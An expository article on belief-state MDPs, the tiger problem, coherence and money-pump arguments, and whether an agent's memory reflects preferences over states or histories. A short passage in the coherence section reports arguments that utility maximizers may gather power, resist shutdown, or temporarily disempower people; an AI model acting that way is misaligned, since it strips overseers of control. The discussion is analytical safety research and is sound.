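# Belief-state MDPs and the distinction between state-based and history-based preferences

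## Hidden states, memory, and preferences over states or histories

A belief-state Markov decision process reformulates a decision problem in which an agent sees only part of its world. It treats the agent's probabilities about the unseen part as the state, so the agent always knows the state. Engineers use it to plan for robots with unreliable sensors, among other things. It also bears on how to interpret any agent whose choices depend on what happened to it earlier. Such an agent may be using the past as evidence about the present, or it may care about the past for its own sake, and the two can look alike to an observer.

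In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent always sees the whole state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. $R(s, a)$ is the reward, a number that measures how good it is, right then, to take $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history changes neither the probabilities of what comes next nor the expected reward.

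The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward. The total may run over a fixed number of steps, or over infinitely many steps with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't need a memory in either case, because it can act optimally using only the current state and, if the number of steps is fixed, the number left.

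A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a large office building, where corridors look much alike and the sensors sometimes misread a corridor as a corner. A POMDP adds a set $\Omega$ of observations and a function $O(s', a, o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has brought the world to state $s'$. It also needs an initial probability for each state, which *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) includes in the definition as $b_0$. The state still determines what happens next and what the agent earns, but it is now a hidden state, and the agent receives only $o$.

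What the agent does have is its history, the sequence of its actions and observations so far:

$$h_t = (a_0, o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

A policy gives an action for each history or, if the agent randomizes, a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ for each action. A policy may ignore most of the history, but it usually performs worse as a result. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot that reacts only to its latest observation must do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, and that occasionally choosing actions at random helps it only a little. In general, the best policy in a POMDP depends on the entire history (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*).

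### The tiger problem

The standard small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a prize is behind the other, and at the start each door is equally likely to hide the tiger. The agent can listen, for a reward of −1, and hear a growl from the left or right that matches the tiger's side 85% of the time. It can also open a door, for a reward of 10 if the door is safe and −100 if it hides the tiger. In the original, the tiger then moves to a random door and the game continues. In the version used from here on, opening either door ends the episode.

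| Action | Reward if the tiger is on the left | Reward if the tiger is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 |
| Open the left door | −100 | +10 |
| Open the right door | +10 | −100 |

That is the complete reward function. Every entry depends on an action and on where the tiger is, and on nothing that happened before.

Now suppose the agent has listened twice and has one action left. If both growls came from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is about 97% (the next section shows how to work this out). Opening the right door then has an expected reward of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100, or about 6.7. If the first growl came from the right and the second from the left, they cancel out and the odds are even again. Opening either door then has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. The agent should listen again because that loses only 1, even though it has no later action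 in which to use what it hears.

In both cases the agent's latest observation was a growl from the left. The tiger may even be behind the same door. The best actions differ because of what the agent heard first.

A single growl is not enough evidence to open a door. With one action left, opening a door beats listening only if the agent's probability $p$ that the door is safe satisfies $10p - 100(1 - p) > -1$, which means $p$ above 0.90, and one growl raises it only to 0.85. With no deadline, the best policy is to count the growls from each side. Kaelbling and colleagues found that in their endless, discounted version, the agent should listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. When the growls are right only 65% of the time, it needs a lead of five, so noisier observations require more memory. In the version that ends when a door opens, with no discounting,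 the agent should wait for a lead of three even when the growls are right 85% of the time. Its expected total reward is then about 5.2, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two.

### Two reasons to act on the past

Someone who watched this agent without seeing the reward table would notice that its choices depend on the past. They could conclude that the agent doesn't know where the tiger is and treats growls as evidence, or that it just likes opening a door after a run of matching growls. We know the first explanation is right because we wrote the table. If someone had found or trained the agent instead of specifying it, there might be no table to check.

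The two explanations correspond to two kinds of preference. A preference is state-based if we can represent it by rewards or utilities attached to states of the world and the actions taken in them, regardless of what came before. A robot that earns a reward for being at a certain location has a state-based preference, and so does the tiger agent. Such an agent's total reward depends on its whole route, but only as a sum of terms that each depend on one state and one action.

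A history-based preference assigns utilities to whole sequences of events, and in the model we are using, these utilities do not reduce to values of single states. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the example of a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand. The robot earns nothing for coffee that nobody ordered, even if the scene at delivery is exactly the same.

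If each agent could see the whole state, the tiger agent would no longer need memory, because it could see which door the tiger is behind and open the other one. The coffee robot would still need to remember whether anyone had asked for coffee, even if it could see every cup and every person in the building.

However, this contrast depends on what the modeler includes in the state. As *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* notes, the coffee reward depends on history only if the state records just the current requests and deliveries. If the state also records whether a request is outstanding, the reward becomes an ordinary function of the state. Bacchus and colleagues wrote an algorithm that automatically adds such information for a large class of rewards, which they express in a logic of statements about the past. One of the main disputes in this area, discussed in a later section,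 is whether these additions make the distinction meaningless.

Some goals are harder to express as preferences over states. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives the example of an author who wants to write a book so timeless that at least one person reads it in every one of the next thousand years. The world need not contain enough information in any single year to determine whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. A modeler can still add a perfect tally of readers to the state, but that tally may not correspond to anything in the author's world.

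Memory for evidence and memory for taste can also occur in the same agent. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies decision makers who see the physical state but whose attitudes to time and risk change with experience, as when a person gets used to a high level of consumption. Haskell's construction merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every future plan they could share, and they remain equivalent after any further step they share. The resulting groups of histories capture the least memory that the preferences require. Under some extra conditions, this memory splits into two parts, one for belief (prediction and the evaluation of risk) and one for taste (current utility and impatience). Without those conditions it may not split, and Haskell's taxonomy includes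 a class of "entangled" preferences, in which the same remembered quantity affects both belief and taste. So even someone who knows an agent's preferences completely may be unable to sort its memory into evidence and taste.

### Coherence and the money pump

Much of the interest in the distinction comes from arguments about coherence. An agent is coherent if it chooses in a way that maximizes expected utility for some utility function over a stated set of outcomes. The classic account of when this is possible comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered an agent that compares lotteries, meaning assignments of probabilities to outcomes, and their theorem rests on four axioms:

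- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, the agent is indifferent between Y and some mixture of X and Z.

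Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate. An agent satisfies all four if and only if it always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function $u$ on the outcomes. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

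The best-known argument for obeying such axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. The candidate prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the candidate has contract A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

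A candidate who knows about all the offers in advance can escape this version by stopping at C, because swapping C for B would lead to paying for A again. Gustafsson therefore puts the payment first. The candidate now decides whether to pay a little to keep A for good, then whether to take B, then whether to take C, and gets A for free after refusing all three. At the last choice, the candidate would take C, since they prefer it to A. Refusing B at the middle choice would then lead to C, so the candidate would take B, which they prefer to C. This means that refusing to pay at the first choice would lead to B, and the candidate prefers A to B even after a small fee. The candidate therefore pays for a contract they could have had for free, despite knowing about all the offers in advance.

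*There are no coherence theorems* criticizes the usual argument that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will act as expected-utility maximizers. The first premise is that an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not do that. The post's objection is that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result does not concern exploitation, and the money-pump arguments, which do, need further assumptions that may be false. The objection is fair, but the conclusion has a separate problem even if the argument works.

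### Utility over what?

Capable agents are said to maximize expected utility over outcomes, but the theorem behind this claim does not specify what counts as an outcome. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* discusses a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another. If the customer cares about which pizza ends up on the table, this is a money pump. But if the customer has no interest in pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, the payments buy entertainment. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives a similar example, in which a traveler pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveler has wasted $150 if the outcomes are cities, but may simply like round trips if the outcomes are whole journeys. Any behavior maximizes some utility function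 over complete histories, so the claim that capable agents maximize utility rules out very little unless the utility function's domain is specified.

The mathematics of rewards has the same gap. Bowling and colleagues take the outcomes to be finite histories of observations and actions. The four axioms then yield a utility $u(h)$ for every history, and one can always define the reward for a new step $t$ as the change that it makes:

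$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. But computing this reward may take a complete memory of $h$. To get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, they have to add a fifth axiom. It requires, roughly, that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor that belongs to that step. Nothing in the first four axioms implies this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which starts from tasks instead of axioms, likewise found combinations of task and environment for which no Markov reward, one without memory of earlier steps, expresses the task.

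Researchers who test language models for coherence face the problem in practice. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment by Tak and colleagues, who checked language models against the four axioms and found widespread violations, with considerably fewer in models that wrote more reasoning before answering. If the trend continues, some models may pass such tests outright. But coherence does not restrict which objective rationalizes the behavior, as *Revealed Rationality* also notes, so a tester who found no violations would still not know whether the model's choices served a preference over states or over histories.

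The difference matters for safety. People who make the coherence argument often predict that expected-utility maximizers will gather power and resist being switched off. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* connects resistance to shutdown to preferences purely about future states, meaning states of the world after a plan ends. An agent with such preferences could disempower people now, put them back in charge much later, and lose nothing by its own standards. The post tentatively proposes an agent that also gives weight to whether humans remain in control along the way. The distinction between final states and the steps before them is not the same as the one between states and histories. A reward for every step at which humans are in control is state-based under the definition above, even though no ranking of final states could replace it.

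## How the belief-state reduction works and what it preserves

A count of growls was enough for the tiger agent. Most POMDPs have no summary that simple, but an agent with a model of its world can always use the model and its history to compute the probability of each hidden state. This probability distribution is called its belief state, or belief. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into two parts, a state estimator that updates the belief after each observation and a policy that picks an action from the belief. Under conditions set out below, an agent built this way can discard its history and still do as well as any agent that keeps it.

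### Updating a belief

Suppose the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$. It first works out where the action has probably left the world, and then gives more weight to the states in which $o$ was likely. Bayes' rule combines the two steps:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all $s'$, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. It is also the probability of observing $o$, given the old belief and the action $a$. The new belief depends only on the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, so we can write it as $b' = SE(b, a, o)$, where $SE$ is the state estimator.

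Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third square from the left is the goal, which the agent recognizes on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each ordinary square. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure it is in the rightmost square, although every observation has been the same.

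An agent generally needs to remember more than the most probable state, because the best action can depend on how uncertain it is. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a lost robot may do best to look for a landmark, which it can't decide to do unless it tracks its uncertainty. In the tiger problem, the tiger is most likely on the left after either one growl or three growls from the left, but the agent should open a door only in the second case.

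Listening doesn't move the tiger, so in that problem the update only has to account for the growl. Each growl from one side multiplies the odds that the tiger is on that side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and growls from opposite sides cancel. The belief therefore depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than the other.

| Lead | Probability that the tiger is on the leading side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
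|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

Ten growls can form 1,024 sequences but produce only 11 distinct beliefs. Most of these sequences are therefore equal-belief histories, meaning different histories of the same length that lead to the same belief.

### The belief MDP

The belief MDP is a fully observed decision problem whose states are the beliefs. The actions stay the same. Once the agent has a belief and has chosen an action, each possible observation leads to exactly one new belief, so the only uncertainty is about which observation will come:

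$$\tau(b, a, b') = \sum_{o\,:\,SE(b,a,o) = b'} \Pr(o \mid b, a).$$

For example, if the tiger agent has a lead of one and listens again, it moves to a lead of two with probability 0.745 and back to even odds with probability 0.255.

The reward for taking an action with a given belief is the average of the original rewards, weighted by the belief:

$$r(b, a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, R(s, a).$$

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that $r(b, a)$ looks strange, because the agent seems to earn rewards just for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the estimator uses a correct model, so the beliefs match the true probabilities and $r(b, a)$ is the true expected reward. The agent can't earn more by being optimistic, because the update rule determines its beliefs. If it could swap in an estimator that always reported the right-hand door to be safe, $r$ would be high at every step, but the agent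 would still open the tiger's door half the time. So $r(b, a)$ is the reward the agent should expect from the original reward table, not a new preference about its own beliefs.

### Why the belief is enough

A policy is belief-based if it gives the same action probabilities after any two histories of equal length that lead to the same belief. In a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations, where the agent acts $N$ times and wants to maximize its expected total reward, some belief-based policy is optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole history or randomize.

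To prove this, write $b_h$ for the belief after history $h$. A policy sees only the history, so once we know $h$, the agent's choice of $a$ is no further evidence about the hidden state. The expected reward for taking $a$ is therefore $r(b_h, a)$. The probability of observing $o$ next is

$$\Pr(o \mid b_h, a) = \sum_{s'} O(s', a, o) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b_h(s),$$

and the belief after that observation is $SE(b_h, a, o)$. In all of these, the history matters only through $b_h$.

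Now work backward from the end. Let $W_t(h)$ be the highest expected reward that any policy can collect from step $t$ onward after history $h$. When no actions are left, it is zero for every history. Suppose that at step $t+1$ it depends only on the belief, so that we can write it as $V_{t+1}(b)$. Then taking action $a$ at step $t$, and acting as well as possible afterward, is worth

$$Q_t(b_h, a) = r(b_h, a) + \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid b_h, a)\, V_{t+1}\big(SE(b_h, a, o)\big).$$

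The right-hand side depends on $h$ only through $b_h$. The agent does best by taking the action with the highest $Q_t$, and randomizing can't beat that because it only averages the actions' values. So $W_t(h) = \max_a Q_t(b_h, a)$. This also depends only on the belief, so the same argument applies at step $t-1$ and at each earlier step. Choosing the action with the highest $Q_t$ at every step, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, gives a belief-based policy that no other policy beats.

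We can apply this to the tiger problem with three actions. With one action left, the agent should open a door only if it has a lead of at least two. The value is then −1 for a lead of zero or one and 6.68 for a lead of two. With two actions left and a lead of one, listening is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1, or about 3.7. Listening for the first growl has a reward of −1 and always produces a lead of one, so the problem is worth about 2.7 at the start. The agent listens twice, then opens a door if the growls agree and listens once more if they don't.

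The best action depends on the number of actions left as well as the belief. With a lead of two and two actions left, opening is worth 6.68 and listening 6.62, so the agent should open. With three actions left, listening is worth 7.4, so it should listen. This is why the definition of a belief-based policy compares only histories of equal length.

Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, derives the same theorem by replacing each term in the expected total with its expectation given the history. The resulting objective is written entirely in terms of beliefs, so the usual theory of MDPs applies. With discounting and no deadline, an agent with a given belief faces the same problem at any time, so an optimal policy can depend on the belief alone.

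*Markov decision processes with observation costs* (Reisinger and Tam, 2023) describes how to translate between the original problem and the belief MDP. Every history of observations and actions corresponds to a sequence of beliefs and actions, so a policy for the belief MDP specifies what the agent does after every history in the original problem. The best achievable expected reward is the same in both problems.

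### Why information has value

With one action left, the tiger agent's best expected reward is 10 if it knows where the tiger is and −1 if it has no idea. More generally, the optimal value is a convex function of the belief. If $b$ is a mixture of two beliefs, the value of $b$ is at most the corresponding average of their values.

To see why, suppose someone flips a coin to decide which of two beliefs describes the agent's situation. An agent that learns the result before acting can ignore it and do what it would have done without it. So learning the result never lowers its expected reward, and may raise it.

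For a finite number of steps, the value is also piecewise linear. Kaelbling and colleagues explain this with policy trees. A policy tree is a complete plan: it specifies a first action, then a second action for each observation that might follow, and so on. If the hidden state is $s$, following tree $p$ has some expected total reward $\alpha_p(s)$. An agent that doesn't know the state gets the average,

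$$V_p(b) = \sum_s b(s)\, \alpha_p(s),$$

which is linear in $b$. The agent picks the best tree for its belief, so the optimal value is the highest of these linear functions at each point. There are finitely many trees, so the result is a convex surface made of flat pieces. (Krishnamurthy works with costs instead of rewards, which turns the surface upside down and makes it concave.)

In the tiger problem with one action left, the trees are the three actions. If $p$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door is worth $110p - 100$, opening the left door is worth $10 - 110p$, and listening is worth −1. The line for listening is highest between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, which matches the threshold of 0.90 found earlier.

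The number of trees grows very fast. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 trees of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three and more than 14 million of four. Most are not the best for any belief, so algorithms save a lot of work by discarding them. Even so, Krishnamurthy describes exact solution as practical only for small problems.

With infinitely many steps, the value function is still convex. However, Hauskrecht (2000) notes in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that it need not consist of finitely many flat pieces, unlike the value function for a finite number of steps.

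The value function is convex in the belief only because the agent can choose its action after it learns something, not because it values certainty for its own sake. The tiger agent gives up reward to hear growls, and it would give up as much as 11 units of reward to learn where the tiger is before its last action. But its reward table gives no reward for knowledge. For any fixed action, the reward $r(b, a)$ is linear in the belief, so learning more does not change the expected reward unless the agent can change its action. A later section covers rewards that are not linear in the belief.

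### From Åström to continuous spaces

Mahajan (2025), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, credits the reduction to Stratonovich's 1960 paper on conditional Markov processes and to Åström (1965), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed that the finite-step value is piecewise linear and convex, and used this in an algorithm that computes the optimal policy. Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, treated discounted problems with no deadline and identified a class of policies whose costs are still piecewise linear.

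This work came from control theory and operations research. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced the approach to artificial intelligence researchers in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, where they criticized the existing algorithms as highly inefficient. Their 1998 paper, the source of most of the examples here, gave a faster algorithm.

Hidden states are often continuous, like the position of a robot. The belief is then a probability distribution over a continuum, and the formulas use integrals instead of sums. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, credit the reduction for such general spaces to Rhenius (1974) and Yushkevich (1976). An optimal policy for the belief MDP still gives an optimal policy for the original problem. But an optimal policy may not exist, since there can be an endless series of policies,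 each better than the last, with no best one.

Kara and Yüksel rule this out with continuity conditions, which come in two versions. The first requires that small changes in the state and action have only small effects on the next state, and that the observation probabilities be continuous in a stronger sense. The second requires the stronger continuity of the state transitions instead, and also requires that the action not affect the sensor.

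Even when an optimal policy exists, the belief may be impractical to compute. Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025) say in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* that this is generally so, except in models with finitely many states and a few special cases, such as linear systems with Gaussian noise. In a linear-Gaussian system, the belief is always Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance describe it completely. In a general nonlinear system, describing the belief can take infinitely many numbers, as Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*.

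Continuous time causes another problem. If we sample a continuously moving system once per second, what the sensor recorded during that second depends on the whole path the system took, not just where it was at the sampling moment. Demirci, Pradhan and Yüksel (2026), in *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information*, point out that the sampled system is therefore not a standard POMDP. They approximate it with a standard POMDP and prove that policies computed from a suitable finite version of that model are nearly optimal for the original system.

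### What the theorem assumes

The agent needs a correct model. Suppose the tiger agent thinks that growls are right 85% of the time, but the true figure is 65%. After two growls from the left, it believes that the right door is safe with probability 0.97 and expects to earn 6.7 by opening it. The true probability is about 0.78, which makes the expected reward about −15. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly and still makes a bad choice. If the agent is unsure how accurate the growls are, a modeler can make the accuracy part of the hidden state, and the theorem applies to the larger problem. But the agent then needs a correct model of that problem, including sensible starting probabilities.

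The hidden state also has to include everything that affects the next state and the next observation. Hauskrecht mentions that beliefs are not sufficient in models where observations or actions are delayed. If each growl reached the agent one step late, a belief about the tiger alone wouldn't include the growl already on its way, so the modeler would have to add that growl to the state.

The agent must either remember its history perfectly or carry its belief forward without error.

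Finally, the agent's goal must be to maximize the expected sum of rewards that depend on the current hidden state and action. The sum may be discounted. The reward may also depend on the next state and observation, because averaging over these gives an ordinary $R(s, a)$.

The coffee robot from the previous section doesn't satisfy this condition if its state leaves out whether anyone has asked for coffee. Two histories could then lead to the same belief about the building even though only one includes a request. Delivering coffee would earn a reward only after the history with the request. The proof would fail at its first step because the belief would no longer determine the expected reward.

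Even with state-based rewards, the belief alone is not enough if the agent wants something other than the expected sum of those rewards. In the original, endless tiger problem, the odds reset to even each time the agent opens a door. Suppose the agent sees what was behind the door and wants to maximize its chance of finishing with a positive total. An agent that has just gained 10 and one that has just lost 100 have the same belief about the tiger, but the second may need to take much bigger risks, so the agent would need to track its winnings as well as its belief.

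### Agents that forget

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) studies agents whose memory may be too small to hold the belief. Each agent has an internal state $z$, which it updates using the previous $z$, the latest action and the latest observation. For example, $z$ could be the belief or a list of the last few observations.

The agent can act optimally using only a summary $z$ of its history if two conditions hold. First, $z$ must predict the expected reward of each action as well as the full history does. Second, $z$ and the action must predict the next value of $z$ as well as the full history and the action do. Beliefs meet both conditions, but a smaller summary may too. For example, if the hidden state included door colors that affected nothing, the agent could drop its belief about the colors and still act optimally.

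When $z$ loses information that matters, some familiar results about optimal policies no longer hold. Suppose the tiger agent remembers only the latest growl, in the version that has no deadline and ends when a door opens. If it must follow the same rule at every step, its best policy is to open the opposite door after the first growl, which gives an expected total of −7.5, compared with 5.2 for an agent that counts growls.

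Now give the forgetful agent a clock, and let it use one rule after odd-numbered growls and another after even-numbered ones:

- After an odd-numbered growl, it opens the left door if the growl came from the right, and otherwise listens again.
- After an even-numbered growl, it opens the right door if the growl came from the left, and otherwise listens again.

If the agent is still playing when it hears an even-numbered growl, the previous growl must have come from the left, because the agent would have opened a door after one from the right. So it opens the right-hand door only when it has heard two more growls from the left than from the right. Its expected total rises to about −2.6. The agent still can't remember the earlier growl, but it can infer where it came from using the clock and the fact that the game isn't over.

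Sinha and Mahajan give a starker example. An agent walks along a row of numbered cells and sees only whether its current cell is odd or even. One action is right in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one each time, and the other is right everywhere else. The right action earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to the start. Nothing is random, so an agent that remembers its past always knows where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total discounted reward is 10. The best fixed rule based only on whether the current cell is odd or even gets about 4. But an agent with no memory except a clock can also get 10 by following a list of actions written in advance.

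In one problem with three states and no observations, the best fixed rule is random. It takes one of the two actions about 39% of the time and does better than either rule that always takes the same action. With perfect recall, randomizing never helps in this way.

The backward induction fails for these agents because they know less later than they did earlier. Mahajan suggests treating the agent at each step as a separate decision maker who can't see everything the earlier ones saw. Planning for the agent is then like coordinating a team whose members have different information.

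Losing a little information usually costs only a little reward. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how badly $z$ predicts rewards, and $\delta$ how badly it predicts its own next value. Sinha and Mahajan show that planning as if $z$ were sufficient loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1 - \gamma}\left[\varepsilon + \gamma\, \delta\, \rho(V)\right],$$

where $\rho(V)$ measures how much the value varies with $z$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the factor in front is 20, so the guarantee is only useful when the errors are small.

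Kara and Yüksel have a similar result for agents that remember a fixed number of recent observations and actions. If the world is noisy enough that old information quickly stops being useful, the loss shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. The tiger problem doesn't meet this condition because the tiger stays put while the agent listens, so the first growl is as informative as the last.

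### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is belief-based. Others may not be. Suppose the tiger agent has heard one growl from each side and the rules now force it to open a door. Both doors are worth −45, so it makes no difference which one it picks. An agent that always opens the door opposite the first growl is acting optimally, but it treats left-then-right differently from right-then-left, and these histories lead to the same belief. Policies that are not optimal can depend on the history in any way at all. So if we find that an agent behaves differently after two equal-belief histories, we haven't found a counterexample to the theorem. (A belief-based policy can still match such an agent's expected reward, as a later section explains.)

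The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent with an optimal policy computes beliefs. The tiger agent can count growls without knowing any probability theory. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent that has chosen a policy tree can follow its branches as observations come in and never update a belief. A designer may still have used beliefs to find the tree.

The full history, together with the starting probabilities, is also a sufficient summary, though a trivial one, and Hauskrecht calls it the complete information state. Any POMDP becomes a fully observed MDP if we treat each history as a state. This MDP is much less convenient than the belief MDP, because its states get longer at every step and the agent never visits the same one twice. But it doesn't require rewards to depend only on hidden states and actions. A reward for delivering coffee that someone asked for earlier is an ordinary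 reward in the MDP of histories, as long as the agent heard the request.

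## The view that an agent's memory serves to track hidden states

On this view, an agent has preferences over states but can't see which state it is in, so it uses its memory to work that out. We can therefore often explain why its actions depend on its history without supposing that it cares about the past.

The case for this view has two steps. First, a competent agent with state-based rewards usually has to use its history, so using it is no evidence of a history-based preference. Second, an agent that is competent at enough different tasks must hold something like a belief in its memory. The first step is sound. Theorems support the second, but they are about what memory must contain, and drawing conclusions about preferences from them requires a further argument.

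### Why a competent agent uses its history

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in the first and has to reach the third, which is a purely state-based goal. The first two states look the same, but the agent needs a different action to move on from each. It never arrives if it always responds to the same observation with the same action, but if it remembers that it has already moved, it can switch actions and arrive in two steps.

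An agent can reach the third state without memory, since choosing at random every time will get it there eventually with probability one. But this may take a while, so an agent with memory does better if delay reduces the reward. In the tiger problem, as we saw, forgetting all but the latest growl turns an expected gain into an expected loss.

An observer might think an agent is equally likely to have state-based or history-based preferences, and then see that the agent's actions depend on its history. A competent agent of either kind would probably behave this way in a world it can't fully see, so the odds should stay about even. To learn more, the observer has to find out how the actions depend on the history, for example whether they differ after two histories that provide the same evidence.

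### Why competence requires something like a belief

The equivalence theorem shows that an agent can act optimally using only its belief, but it does not show that a good agent's memory must contain anything like a belief.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* argues that under some conditions an agent's memory must track hidden states. (The title refers to a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which the post criticizes for proving much less than they claimed.) The post considers an agent that receives some data, decides what to keep, and only later learns which decision it faces. Suppose that for any two different beliefs the data could support, there is some possible later decision where the best choice differs between them. To always decide optimally, the agent must then remember enough to tell those beliefs apart. If it also stores as little as possible, its memory is equivalent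 to the belief that the data supports.

This argument assumes that the agent is optimal. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version for agents that are good but not necessarily optimal, using bets about future observations. An evaluator picks a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as a success. The agent bets yes or no on whether the actions will produce an observation sequence in that set, and wins if it is right.

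Let $p$ be the true probability of success given the agent's history. If the agent bets yes with probability $x$, it wins with probability $V = xp + (1-x)(1-p)$. The best it could do is $V^* = \max(p, 1-p)$. Its normalized regret is the fraction of this that it gives up:

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*}.$$

If $p$ differs from 1/2 by $m$, then $V^*$ is $1/2 + m$, and betting the wrong way lowers the chance of winning by $2m$. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability $w$ therefore has regret

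$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}.$$

Mistakes cause little regret when $p$ is near 1/2 and a lot when it is near 0 or 1. If $m$ is at least $\gamma$, the regret is at least $w \cdot c(\gamma)$, where $c(\gamma) = 4\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$.

Memory comes in when the agent faces the same bet after two different histories. Nayebi considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation, so the agent can't distinguish them by what it sees now. An agent's memory merges two histories if it is in the same state after both. Let $q$ be the probability that, for a randomly drawn pair and bet, the memory merges the pair and the bet calls for opposite confident answers. That means that success has a probability of at least $1/2 + \gamma$ after one history and at most $1/2 - \gamma$ after the other. Nayebi's Theorem 5 states that the agent's average regret is then at least

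$$q \cdot \frac{c(\gamma)}{2}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the agent bets yes with the same probability $x$ after either of two merged histories. It is wrong with probability $1-x$ after one and $x$ after the other, which averages to 1/2 for any $x$. The average regret on such a pair is therefore at least $c(\gamma)/2$, even if the agent randomizes.

In the tiger problem, suppose one agent hears growls from the left, left, and right, and another hears them from the left, right, and right. Both heard the latest growl from the right, but the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 after the first history and 0.15 after the second. The evaluator asks them to bet on whether they would see the tiger if they opened the left door. If this is the only pair and the only bet, a memory that holds just the latest growl merges every pair, so $q = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.35$, $c(\gamma)$ is $1.4/1.7$,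 or about 0.82, so the regret is at least 0.41.

Here the bound is exact. An agent that can't tell the histories apart wins half the time on average, while an agent that counts growls wins 85% of the time, and $1 - 0.5/0.85$ is about 0.41. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the loss from merging the histories would be only 0.09.

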